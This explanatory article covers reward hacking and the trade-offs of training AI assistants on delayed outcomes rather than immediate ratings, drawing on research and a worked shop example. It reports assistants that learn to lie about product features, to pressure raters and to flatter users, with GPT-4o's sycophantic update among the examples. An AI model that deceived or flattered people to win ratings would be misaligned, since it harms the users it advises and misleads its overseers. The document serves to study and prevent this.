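# Feedback Delay and Gaming in Training on Long-Term Outcomes

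## What it means to train on a late outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it try actions and scoring the results. The program receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The program's designers choose what the reward measures and when to measure it. Immediate scores are easy to collect in large numbers, but the program can often learn to raise them without doing the job they stand for. Scoring weeks or months later, once the consequences are known, often prevents this. Late scores are scarcer, though, and depend more on chance, and it is harder to tell which of many earlier decisions produced them. Designers face this choice with chat assistants, AI agents that carry out long tasks, and recommender systems, which pick the video or product to show a user next.

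Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions and recommends products. A customer who wants an 8K television asks it which of three models to buy. At the end of the chat, the customer can rate the chatbot from one to five stars, and the shop could train it on that rating. The shop could also wait a month and train on whether the customer returns the television, or wait a year and train on whether the customer still buys from the shop.

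The assistant's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose its next message. The *true objective* is what the designers want from it, such as customers ending up with products that meet their needs at a fair price. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, could measure something close to this because they built a simulated shop of the same kind and knew every product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Any other customer scored the lowest price of an adequate product divided by the price they paid.

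A real shop has no such number and must train on stand-ins. The star rating is an *early signal*, available at or soon after the action. The return and the purchases a year later are *late signals*, which the shop can measure only after consequences have appeared. Online advertising has the same split. *Gradient-free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards* (2020) points out that a click shows up within seconds of the ad, while the sale can take hours or days, if it happens at all. Late signals are still stand-ins, because some people keep a bad television to avoid repacking it, and some stay with a shop because no other shop delivers to their village.

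### From reward to gaming

A policy gives each possible action a probability, and training shifts those probabilities. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used one of the simplest training methods. A language model wrote 96 solutions to each school mathematics problem. In one version of the method, the researchers kept the solutions that reached the correct answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Other algorithms weight attempts by their reward instead of discarding the failures, but they also make actions that led to higher reward more probable. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) states the general aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over an *episode*, which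 is one complete attempt from the first action to the final reward.

The same cycle can run on the shopping assistant, with star ratings as the filter. Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, but some replies gloss over this, and the customers who read them leave happier. Those replies then pass the filter more often, and the next version of the assistant produces more like them. The procedure treats the stars the same way whether they came from good advice or a pleasant falsehood.

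This is *gaming*, which means raising the measured reward without serving the true objective. Most of the literature calls it reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r*(x, y) for the true value of answer y to prompt x and r̃(x, y) for the reward that training uses, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Gaming then means that the policy drifts towards answers with high r̃ and low r*. *Tampering* is gaming by interfering with the measurement, as when the assistant tells customers that a low rating will cost a human employee a bonus.

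Reinforcement learning does seem to make models exploit loopholes more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. These results come from one model family under one test protocol, so the size of the increase may not generalize, but the filtering explanation would predict an increase.

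The general principle is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, where marks track knowledge until the incentives are strong enough for students to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that as training optimises the reward more strongly, performance on the true objective first improves, then peaks and declines. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, pairing randomly generated true rewards with imperfect substitutes. They found the decline in 19.3% of their experiments.

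Few substitute rewards are guaranteed to be safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all possible policies, almost the only unhackable rewards are the true reward on a different scale and a constant reward, which provides no training signal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a weaker standard, under which a substitute is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the substitute leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieves.

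That definition fits the shop well. Among human sales staff, highly rated conversations are probably mostly helpful ones. But that correlation depends on how sales staff behave, and it may not hold for an assistant trained over a million conversations to get high ratings. Return rates and repeat business are also only correlated with helpfulness, but the argument for using these late signals is that the correlations are harder to break.

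### Lag, episode length and optimization horizon

People who disagree about delayed rewards often have different delays in mind. In the simplest version of the shop, a customer asks one question, the assistant sends one recommendation, the customer rates it within seconds, and training adjusts the recommendation based on that rating alone.

The shop could instead score the same recommendation by whether the customer returns the television within thirty days. This lengthens the *lag*, the time between an action and the arrival of its reward. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) describe lag alone by saying that feedback on the decision made at time t arrives at time t + τ, where τ = 0 is the ordinary case. The assistant may advise a thousand more customers before the first television comes back, and since τ can differ from one decision to the next,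 feedback on a recent recommendation can arrive before feedback on an older one.

If customers who give instant ratings instead rate a whole conversation, after the assistant has sent twenty messages about budget, room size and brands, the delay is still only minutes. But the episode is longer, which makes *credit assignment* harder, because the learner has to work out which of the twenty messages affected the rating. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difficulty. Sometimes an early action helps only if the right later actions follow, as picking up a key helps only if somebody then opens the door. In other cases the early action determines the result by itself, and the learner has to ignore everything that happened in between. They also separate delayed rewards from sparse ones. If only one customer in a thousand returns a product, returns are a sparse signal even when they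 happen the same afternoon.

Lag and episode length can also grow together, but they remain separate quantities in the mathematics. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies a model in which the learner completes an episode of many actions and gets the feedback on it only some number of episodes later.

The *optimization horizon* is how far ahead training counts rewards. If the customer returns every week and instantly rates a single recommendation each time, training can adjust each recommendation using only its own rating, or it can also count the ratings from later visits. Training usually does this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which weights the rewards from an action onwards as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0, only today's rating counts, while with γ = 0.9, a rating ten visits ahead has about 35%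 of the weight of today's.

| Version of the shop | Actions per reward | Reward arrives after | Ratings or returns credited to an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One recommendation | Seconds | This visit's |
| Longer lag | One recommendation | Thirty days | This visit's |
| Longer episode | Twenty messages | Minutes | This visit's |
| Longer horizon | One recommendation | Seconds | This visit's and later visits' |

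The separation is cleaner in the table than in practice. The last column counts the horizon in visits. If we count it in messages, the horizon must grow with the episode whenever the only reward comes at the end, because otherwise the first nineteen messages would earn nothing. It doesn't have to grow if every step has its own reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets γ = 0 on tasks that take several steps, so the horizon is shorter than the episode. An overseer adds an immediate reward for actions that look useful for later steps, which keeps the policy from neglecting the future.

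Designers also can't fix the horizon just by choosing what to call an episode. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the unit that designers reward and label as an episode from the period over which training actually pushes a model to care about consequences. It describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day is an episode and training ignores tomorrow, the agent should learn to take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith reports, some simple agents did learn this. Others, trained with the Q-learning algorithm, which nominally ignored later episodes, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time.

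The reward "still buying after a year" lengthens all three at once. It arrives a year late, covers every message in perhaps a dozen chats, and credits the first chat with what happened after the twelfth. One person may argue that delay curbs gaming, because a television without 8K resolution disappoints its owner sooner or later. Another may argue that delay invites gaming, because training on distant rewards favours plans that reach further ahead. Both may be right, since the first argument is about lag and the second is about the horizon.

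### Scoring results and scoring steps

*Outcome-based supervision* scores the result, such as whether the television was returned. *Process-based supervision* scores the steps. A reviewer reads the transcript and marks each message, checking whether the claim about resolution was true and whether the question about budget was worth asking. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the learner sees a reward for every step or only the total for the whole attempt. Either method can be fast or slow. Software tests deliver an outcome in seconds, while an expert might need weeks to review the steps of a legal argument.

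Mathematics allows a fairly clean comparison because the outcome is available at once. Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of test problems wrong, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human worked solutions. But among correct answers, human reviewers found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the other's, though the reviewers disagreed enough to make these figures rough. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) later reported that process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of training data, and identified bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as the main weakness of checking final answers. Similarly, if the shop judges sales by returns, a bad television that nobody sends back counts as a good sale.

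Process supervision also removes one incentive to tamper. Uesato and colleagues suggest that an assistant trained to maximise customers' total satisfaction could nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a reviewer scores each action on its own merits, a later change in the customer's preferences doesn't raise that action's score. But the reviewer has to understand the work. Designers can train a chip-layout system using measurements of power consumption and chip area, whereas judging each placement would take detailed expertise. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcomes are the better target when they can be measured reliably and completely, but a shop's sales ledger is at best a partial measure.

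A reviewer who scores steps before the results are known can give only *foresight feedback*, a judgment of what an action will probably lead to. A persuasive assistant can influence that judgment. An evaluator gives *hindsight feedback* after seeing real or simulated results. The research organisation Ought (2022) describes a range of ways to train an AI adviser for business decisions. At one end, designers train it on business returns or other long-term measures. At the other, process-based end, it imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. In between, it imitates human choices but uses a predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look equally good beforehand. Ought prefers the process-based end, partly because it worries that systems will game outcome measures and partly because some work, such as long-range forecasting, has no outcomes to train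 on yet.

A shop that trains on outcomes still has to choose how long to wait before measuring them. Each step from the star rating to the return, and then to next year's purchases, should reduce the reward for the pleasant falsehood about 8K resolution. Each step also delays the training signal, lets more events unrelated to the assistant affect it (the customer loses a job, a rival holds a sale), and may spread a single score over more messages. The shop has to judge when the reduction in gaming outweighs these problems.

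## How early ratings are gamed, and what judging by results changes

The customer in the television shop rates the chat before the television arrives. They know whether the assistant was quick and polite, but they have to guess whether the television will do what they need, based mostly on what the assistant has just told them. An assistant can exploit this by inventing or exaggerating good features and leaving out or playing down bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call "positive illusion".

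This matters because people often take chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites evidence that people tend not to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justifies it badly. That offers some protection, but training on ratings will probably make the justifications more convincing too.

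### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues put the problem into definitions. The customer talks to the assistant until time k and then acts for N further steps, buying the television, unpacking it and watching it. The utility of those steps is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the customer does, γ is the discount factor and θ stands for the customer's underlying preferences, which the assistant doesn't know in advance.

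The *foresight value* is the expected utility if the world is as the customer believes it to be after the chat. The *hindsight value* is the expected utility if the world is as a separate model of the world predicts. The chat affects the hindsight value only through what the customer decides to buy. It affects the foresight value both through that decision and by changing what the customer thinks they are buying.

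Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The assistant falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K, and the customer becomes 95% sure that it does. On the simulated shop's scale, a television without the required feature scores −1 and the cheapest adequate one scores 1, so the customer expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 and rates the chat accordingly. If the assistant had honestly said that no television in the shop qualified, the customer would have bought nothing, for a score of 0. Foresight feedback therefore favours the lie, although its hindsight value is −1 according to a model given the product's actual features.

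The shop could get hindsight feedback by waiting for customers to unpack their televisions, but this is slow, and giving people bad advice to see what happens is hard to defend. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate the purchase and its result, which the evaluator sees before making a judgment. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) and compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the evaluator judges the conversation as soon as it ends.

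An invented result can stand in for a real one even if the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose it takes the television for an 8K model in 30% of its runs. The lie then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is still worse than honesty. The assistant can't raise that figure by being more persuasive, because the designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A more persuasive assistant would sell more of these televisions and lose an average of 0.4 on each.

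A simulator that is independent of the conversation can still be too inaccurate, though. If this one were wrong in 60% of its runs, the lie would earn 0.2 and training would favour it. The assistant can't create such errors by talking, but training can still exploit existing ones, such as always overrating a particular brand.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if an evaluator sees only N steps of results, the later steps can change the difference in utility between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that the evaluator sometimes picks the worse assistant, but does so less often when the difference in utility is larger. As N grows, this evaluator's choices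 converge to those they would make if they could see the whole future.

The theorem covers an evaluator who sees outcomes only up to some point and values those outcomes correctly. It doesn't model an evaluator whom the assistant has misled, or a simulator that gets the results wrong. The argument that evaluators are harder to persuade in hindsight comes from the definitions and needs experiments to support it.

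### Training on simulated results

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in three settings where an assistant gives advice: a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the customer could choose one of three options, each with a price and eight features, or none. A product description could list a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified, so the assistant could bluff about the missing details. The assistant saw all the descriptions, while the customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask the assistant about the options.

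The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and supplied the feedback. It compared conversations from two shops and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. It made this choice right after the conversations in RLHF, but in RLHS it first learned how the purchases had turned out. With partial hindsight, the customer learned only about the product they had bought, while with "oracle" hindsight they learned everything about all three products. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training.

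The researchers used two main training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first fits a reward model to predict the evaluator's choices. The assistant then writes new replies, and PPO reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the stored comparisons.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4.9 stars out of five, and an average utility of −0.71. Utility is below zero only when a customer buys a product without the required feature, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility 0.18. For Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility with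 restaurants and courses, while hindsight raised utility.

The customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The marketplace had two 8K models, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third television that cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 model.

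When the feedback was immediate, DPO did less damage than PPO, with a utility of −0.51 against −0.71. This fits Goodhart's law, since PPO keeps generating new replies, giving it more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates. With partial hindsight, both algorithms reached 0.18, which is still far below the maximum of 1, even allowing for the customers who had no adequate product to buy.

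The most direct test of the theory replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which predicts results less accurately. If hindsight worked mainly because a stronger model supplied good information, this change should have undone much of the gain. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. An assistant can apparently learn to be more honest from a mediocre simulator, as long as the simulator doesn't see the assistant's sales talk.

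Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested models trained only on the marketplace using TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. Average accuracy on its hallucination tests, which check for made-up information, was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. RLHF also made the model slightly more likely to change its answers to suit a user's stated preferences, and RLHS made it slightly less likely.

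However, partial hindsight leaves a gap that training can exploit. In one conversation, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, got the adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper one. That purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, so the harm was small compared with that of a false claim about the racks. But the customer's hindsight didn't reveal this harm, and a real shop's return figures wouldn't either.

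### Shoppers who rated twice

Language models had done all the rating up to this point, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to shop with the two kinds of assistant. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one with partial hindsight. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the first assistant and ten used the second. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, then asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from one to five. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

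| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop that looked only at the first rating would see almost no difference between the assistants and would slightly prefer the one most of whose customers wanted their money back. The assistants' second ratings differ by more than a full star.

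The first rating was also more informative for the hindsight-trained assistant. People who gave it higher immediate ratings tended to get higher utility (p = 0.0005), while Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other assistant (p = 0.47). This may be because customers of the more honest assistant based their forecasts on accurate information. But if the shop went back to training on immediate ratings, it would again reward the assistant for misleading people.

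The results are strong for such a small study, but it tested hindsight on an easy case. Whether a television has 8K is easy to verify, and the experimenters told buyers the answer. Each participant made one purchase to meet an assigned requirement, risked none of their own money, and chose among a few questions with pre-written answers. By contrast, someone who takes a chatbot's advice about changing careers may not know for years whether it was good, and may never know how the alternative would have gone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

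The training relied on customers simulated by a language model. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. The model's decisions to buy or leave matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the agreement is perfect, and the check covered only the same simple kind of shopping. The assistants were also small, and old by 2026 standards. A more capable assistant might find ways to influence what the evaluator sees later, which neither the simulations nor the human study tested.

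These experiments also had almost no delay, since the simulator produced a result at once and the human buyers learned theirs in the same five-minute session. They therefore measure how much an evaluator gains from knowing the result, without the noise and lost time that come with waiting for a real one.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

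The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

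This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They give a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. In both accounts, user approval contributed to the flattery, but neither shows how much of it would have remained without the thumbs data.

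OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups, and the users liked it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

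The expert testers gave foresight feedback, just as the users did, without having seen any long-term consequences, but theirs was better. This may be partly because they knew how the company wanted the model to behave and weren't relying on it for advice about their own lives. Waiting for results is therefore only one remedy for misleading ratings. Raters who can recognise flattery may catch it before the results are known, although OpenAI also had numbers that conflicted with its testers' judgment.

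### Approval before and after acting

Advice about relationships or health is harder to score than a television, but users sometimes come back and report what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such reports in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They were studying "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In a typical case, a user has the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and sends them word for word. Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

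The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a classifier to identify those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than they did the average rated interaction, and this was true for all three kinds of harm.

Approval was far lower where the conversation showed that a user had already acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them, then came back to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". This resembles the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 among Liang and colleagues' shoppers, but the comparison is looser because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than asking the same person twice. Their classifier also identified harm partly from expressions of regret, so we should expect low ratings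 in that group almost by definition. Users who were happy with the message they sent had less reason to come back and say so.

The opposite result for false beliefs is harder to dismiss. Approval was above average where users had adopted a false belief with the assistant's encouragement. Sharma and colleagues describe people who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Some lost money or became isolated, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret. They interpreted the consequences through the belief the assistant had helped create. In Liang and colleagues' terms, the assistant had influenced the hindsight judgment as well as the forecast. Their simulator avoids this by judging the result without reference to the conversation, which a user who lives with the result can't do.

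These ratings can influence training even if designers don't reward thumbs-ups directly. Companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, and tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so we can infer little about how often this happens in ordinary use.

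### Flattery and coming back

If same-day ratings are unreliable, a company might instead measure whether users come back. For GPT-4o, the two measures gave the same result. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, of the versions OpenAI tested in April 2025, users preferred the replies of the one it later released and were more likely to return to it daily. The company was already using daily and weekly return rates as an important measure of success.

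Experiments suggest that this wasn't a fluke. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or condemned their actions. People who talked to the endorsing version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50% after the flattering one.

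People who say they intend to return may not do so. The comparison also probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an AI that told people they were wrong, and some of them may have disliked hearing it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and they followed people for longer. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

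The flattering AI's ratings stayed higher than the neutral version's throughout the three weeks. They should have fallen if flattery disappointed people as reliably as a false claim about 8K. Users of the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also came 0.37 points closer than the neutral group, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice. In a separate study, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

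The same three weeks produced a small harm that these ratings didn't capture. Users of the flattering AI reported an average satisfaction of 5.51 out of seven with their real-world social interactions, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which users judge their friends. A user who finds friends less satisfying has no obvious reason to blame the chatbot, so even a late survey about the chatbot won't detect this, though a survey about the user's social life might.

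We can't tell from the trial whether flattery brings people back, because participants earned a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, and dropout rates didn't differ significantly between groups. Three weeks may also be too short for bad advice to harm the people who took it. But the trial does weaken the idea that asking users later is enough. The rate at which users come back is harder to interpret than the rate at which televisions are returned to a shop, because it counts both users who received good advice and users who just enjoy the company.

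Some users had become very attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, but Fortune (2026) reported that they were in revolt, partly because they found its successor cold. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating from the start. A comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT nevertheless told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

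## What waiting costs in noise and lost time, and when it pays

When the television shop judges a chat by whether the customer still buys there a year later, the result also reflects a year of events unrelated to the assistant. If each month adds an independent random disturbance of the same size, the variance of the result is twelve times as large after a year as after a month, and its standard deviation is about 3.5 times as large. The shop also gets fewer results, because a customer who chats once a month can give twelve ratings in a year but provides only one result for whether they stayed.

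Averaging reduces noise because random events push some results up and others down, and these effects partly cancel. The standard error of an average over n independent cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not reduce bias, though. If flattery adds 0.1 to every rating, the average of a million ratings is still 0.1 too high.

The square root makes small effects on late outcomes expensive to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users a test needs in each of two groups:

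n = 2ω(z + 0.84)²/τ²

Here ω is the variance of one user's outcome, τ is the size of the effect, z is the threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers renew a yearly membership, and a better assistant would raise this to 91%. With a one-sided 5% threshold (z = 1.645), the shop would need about 11,000 customers in each group. If the increase were only to 90.1%, it would need about 1.1 million in each group.

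Most companies don't wait that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, but they monitor the outcomes they care about by the quarter or the year. The participants agreed that experiments long enough to observe those outcomes directly would be infeasible.

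### A worked comparison

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when waiting is worth it. The shop wants to know how much more value customers get from an honest sales script than from a flattering one. It handles r test conversations a day for T days and then has to decide. The early signal has a bias b and random variation s per conversation. The late signal has no bias but more random variation, S, and it arrives after a lag of d days. The expected squared error of each estimate is its squared bias plus its variance:

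early signal: b² + s²/(rT)

late signal: S²/(r(T − d))

The late signal has fewer usable days because conversations from the last d days have no results yet. Let b = 0.1, s = 1, S = 5, T = 30 and d = 14.

| Conversations a day | Bias of the early signal | Squared error, early | Squared error, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

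With 1,000 conversations a day, nearly all of the early signal's error is bias, and more ratings can't reduce it. With 50 a day, the late signal is too noisy and the ratings win. The two errors are equal when

r = [S²/(T − d) − s²/T]/b²,

which is about 153 conversations a day.

The last row of the table shows what happens if training makes the early signal more biased. The bias of 0.1 might describe ratings of human sales staff, but if training an assistant on those ratings raises the bias to 0.3, break-even falls to about 17 conversations a day. A shop that compared the two signals before training began could therefore choose the wrong one to train on.

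The length of the test matters as much as the lag. If the shop runs the test for 90 days instead of 30, break-even falls from 153 to about 32, because 76 days of conversations have matured instead of 16. With a 30-day test and a 25-day lag, break-even rises to about 497.

If the late signal also has a bias, c, the denominator of the break-even formula becomes b² − c². With b = 0.1 and c = 0.08, the shop needs about 425 conversations a day for waiting to break even. If c is as large as b, waiting never helps in this model, because the shop gets a noisier answer that is just as wrong. This could easily happen with a chatbot whose flattery makes people both rate it highly and come back. A larger sample can't fix this, so a company has to ask whether the late outcome is harder to raise by means such as flattery.

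The shop only has to pick the better script, so squared error is not quite the right measure either. Suppose the honest script is better by 0.05 and the ratings favour the flattering one by 0.1. Assuming normally distributed errors, at 50 conversations a day the shop would pick the honest script only about 3% of the time using the ratings and about 61% of the time using the late signal, even though the late signal has nearly three times the squared error. At 1,000 a day, it would choose correctly about 90% of the time with the late signal and almost never with the ratings. If the honest script were better by 0.3, the ratings would still exaggerate the flattering script's merits, but they would almost always lead to the right choice, because the bias would be smaller than the real difference between the scripts.

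### Larger experiments can use noisier metrics

Technology companies face this choice whenever they test a change to a product. They call the outcome they ultimately care about the "north star" and the faster or more sensitive substitutes "proxy metrics". Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the change's true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

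quality = corr(Δᴺ, Δᴾ)/√(1 + Ξ/Var(Δᴾ)),

where Δᴺ and Δᴾ are the true effects of a change on the north star and on the proxy, and the correlation and variance run across many different changes. Ξ is the noise in the measured effect on the proxy, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of users n grows.

Suppose one proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the long-term outcome, but its noise ratio, the variance of its noise divided by the variance of its true effects, is 8. A second proxy has a correlation of only 0.5 but a noise ratio of 0.2. The first has a quality of 0.30 and the second 0.46, so the company should use the second. With ten times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.8 and 0.02. The first proxy's quality rises to 0.67 and the second's to 0.50, so the company should switch to the first.

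Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 past tests of a recommendation system, each with roughly a million to a hundred million users, using three proxies that experts thought relevant to long-term satisfaction. One proxy produced a statistically significant result in only 6.2% of tests but agreed well with the long-term outcome, scoring 0.611 on a measure that subtracts contradictions from agreements. Another produced a significant result in 36.8% of tests but scored only 0.222. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) likewise found that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the worse it is at detecting movements in the long-term metric.

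The best combination of the three proxies put more weight on the noisier but better-aligned metrics as the number of users in the test grew. On tests held out from the fitting, this combination had a quality of 0.302, against 0.258 for the best single proxy. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.302 means that the combination and the true long-term effect have the same sign only about 60% of the time.

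Chou, who works at Netflix, studied what to do when a test measures both the proxy and the north star. The proposal is to decide on a weighted average, aP̂ + (1 − a)Ŷ, where P̂ and Ŷ are the measured effects on the proxy and the north star. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²)2Ω/n)⁻¹Γ.

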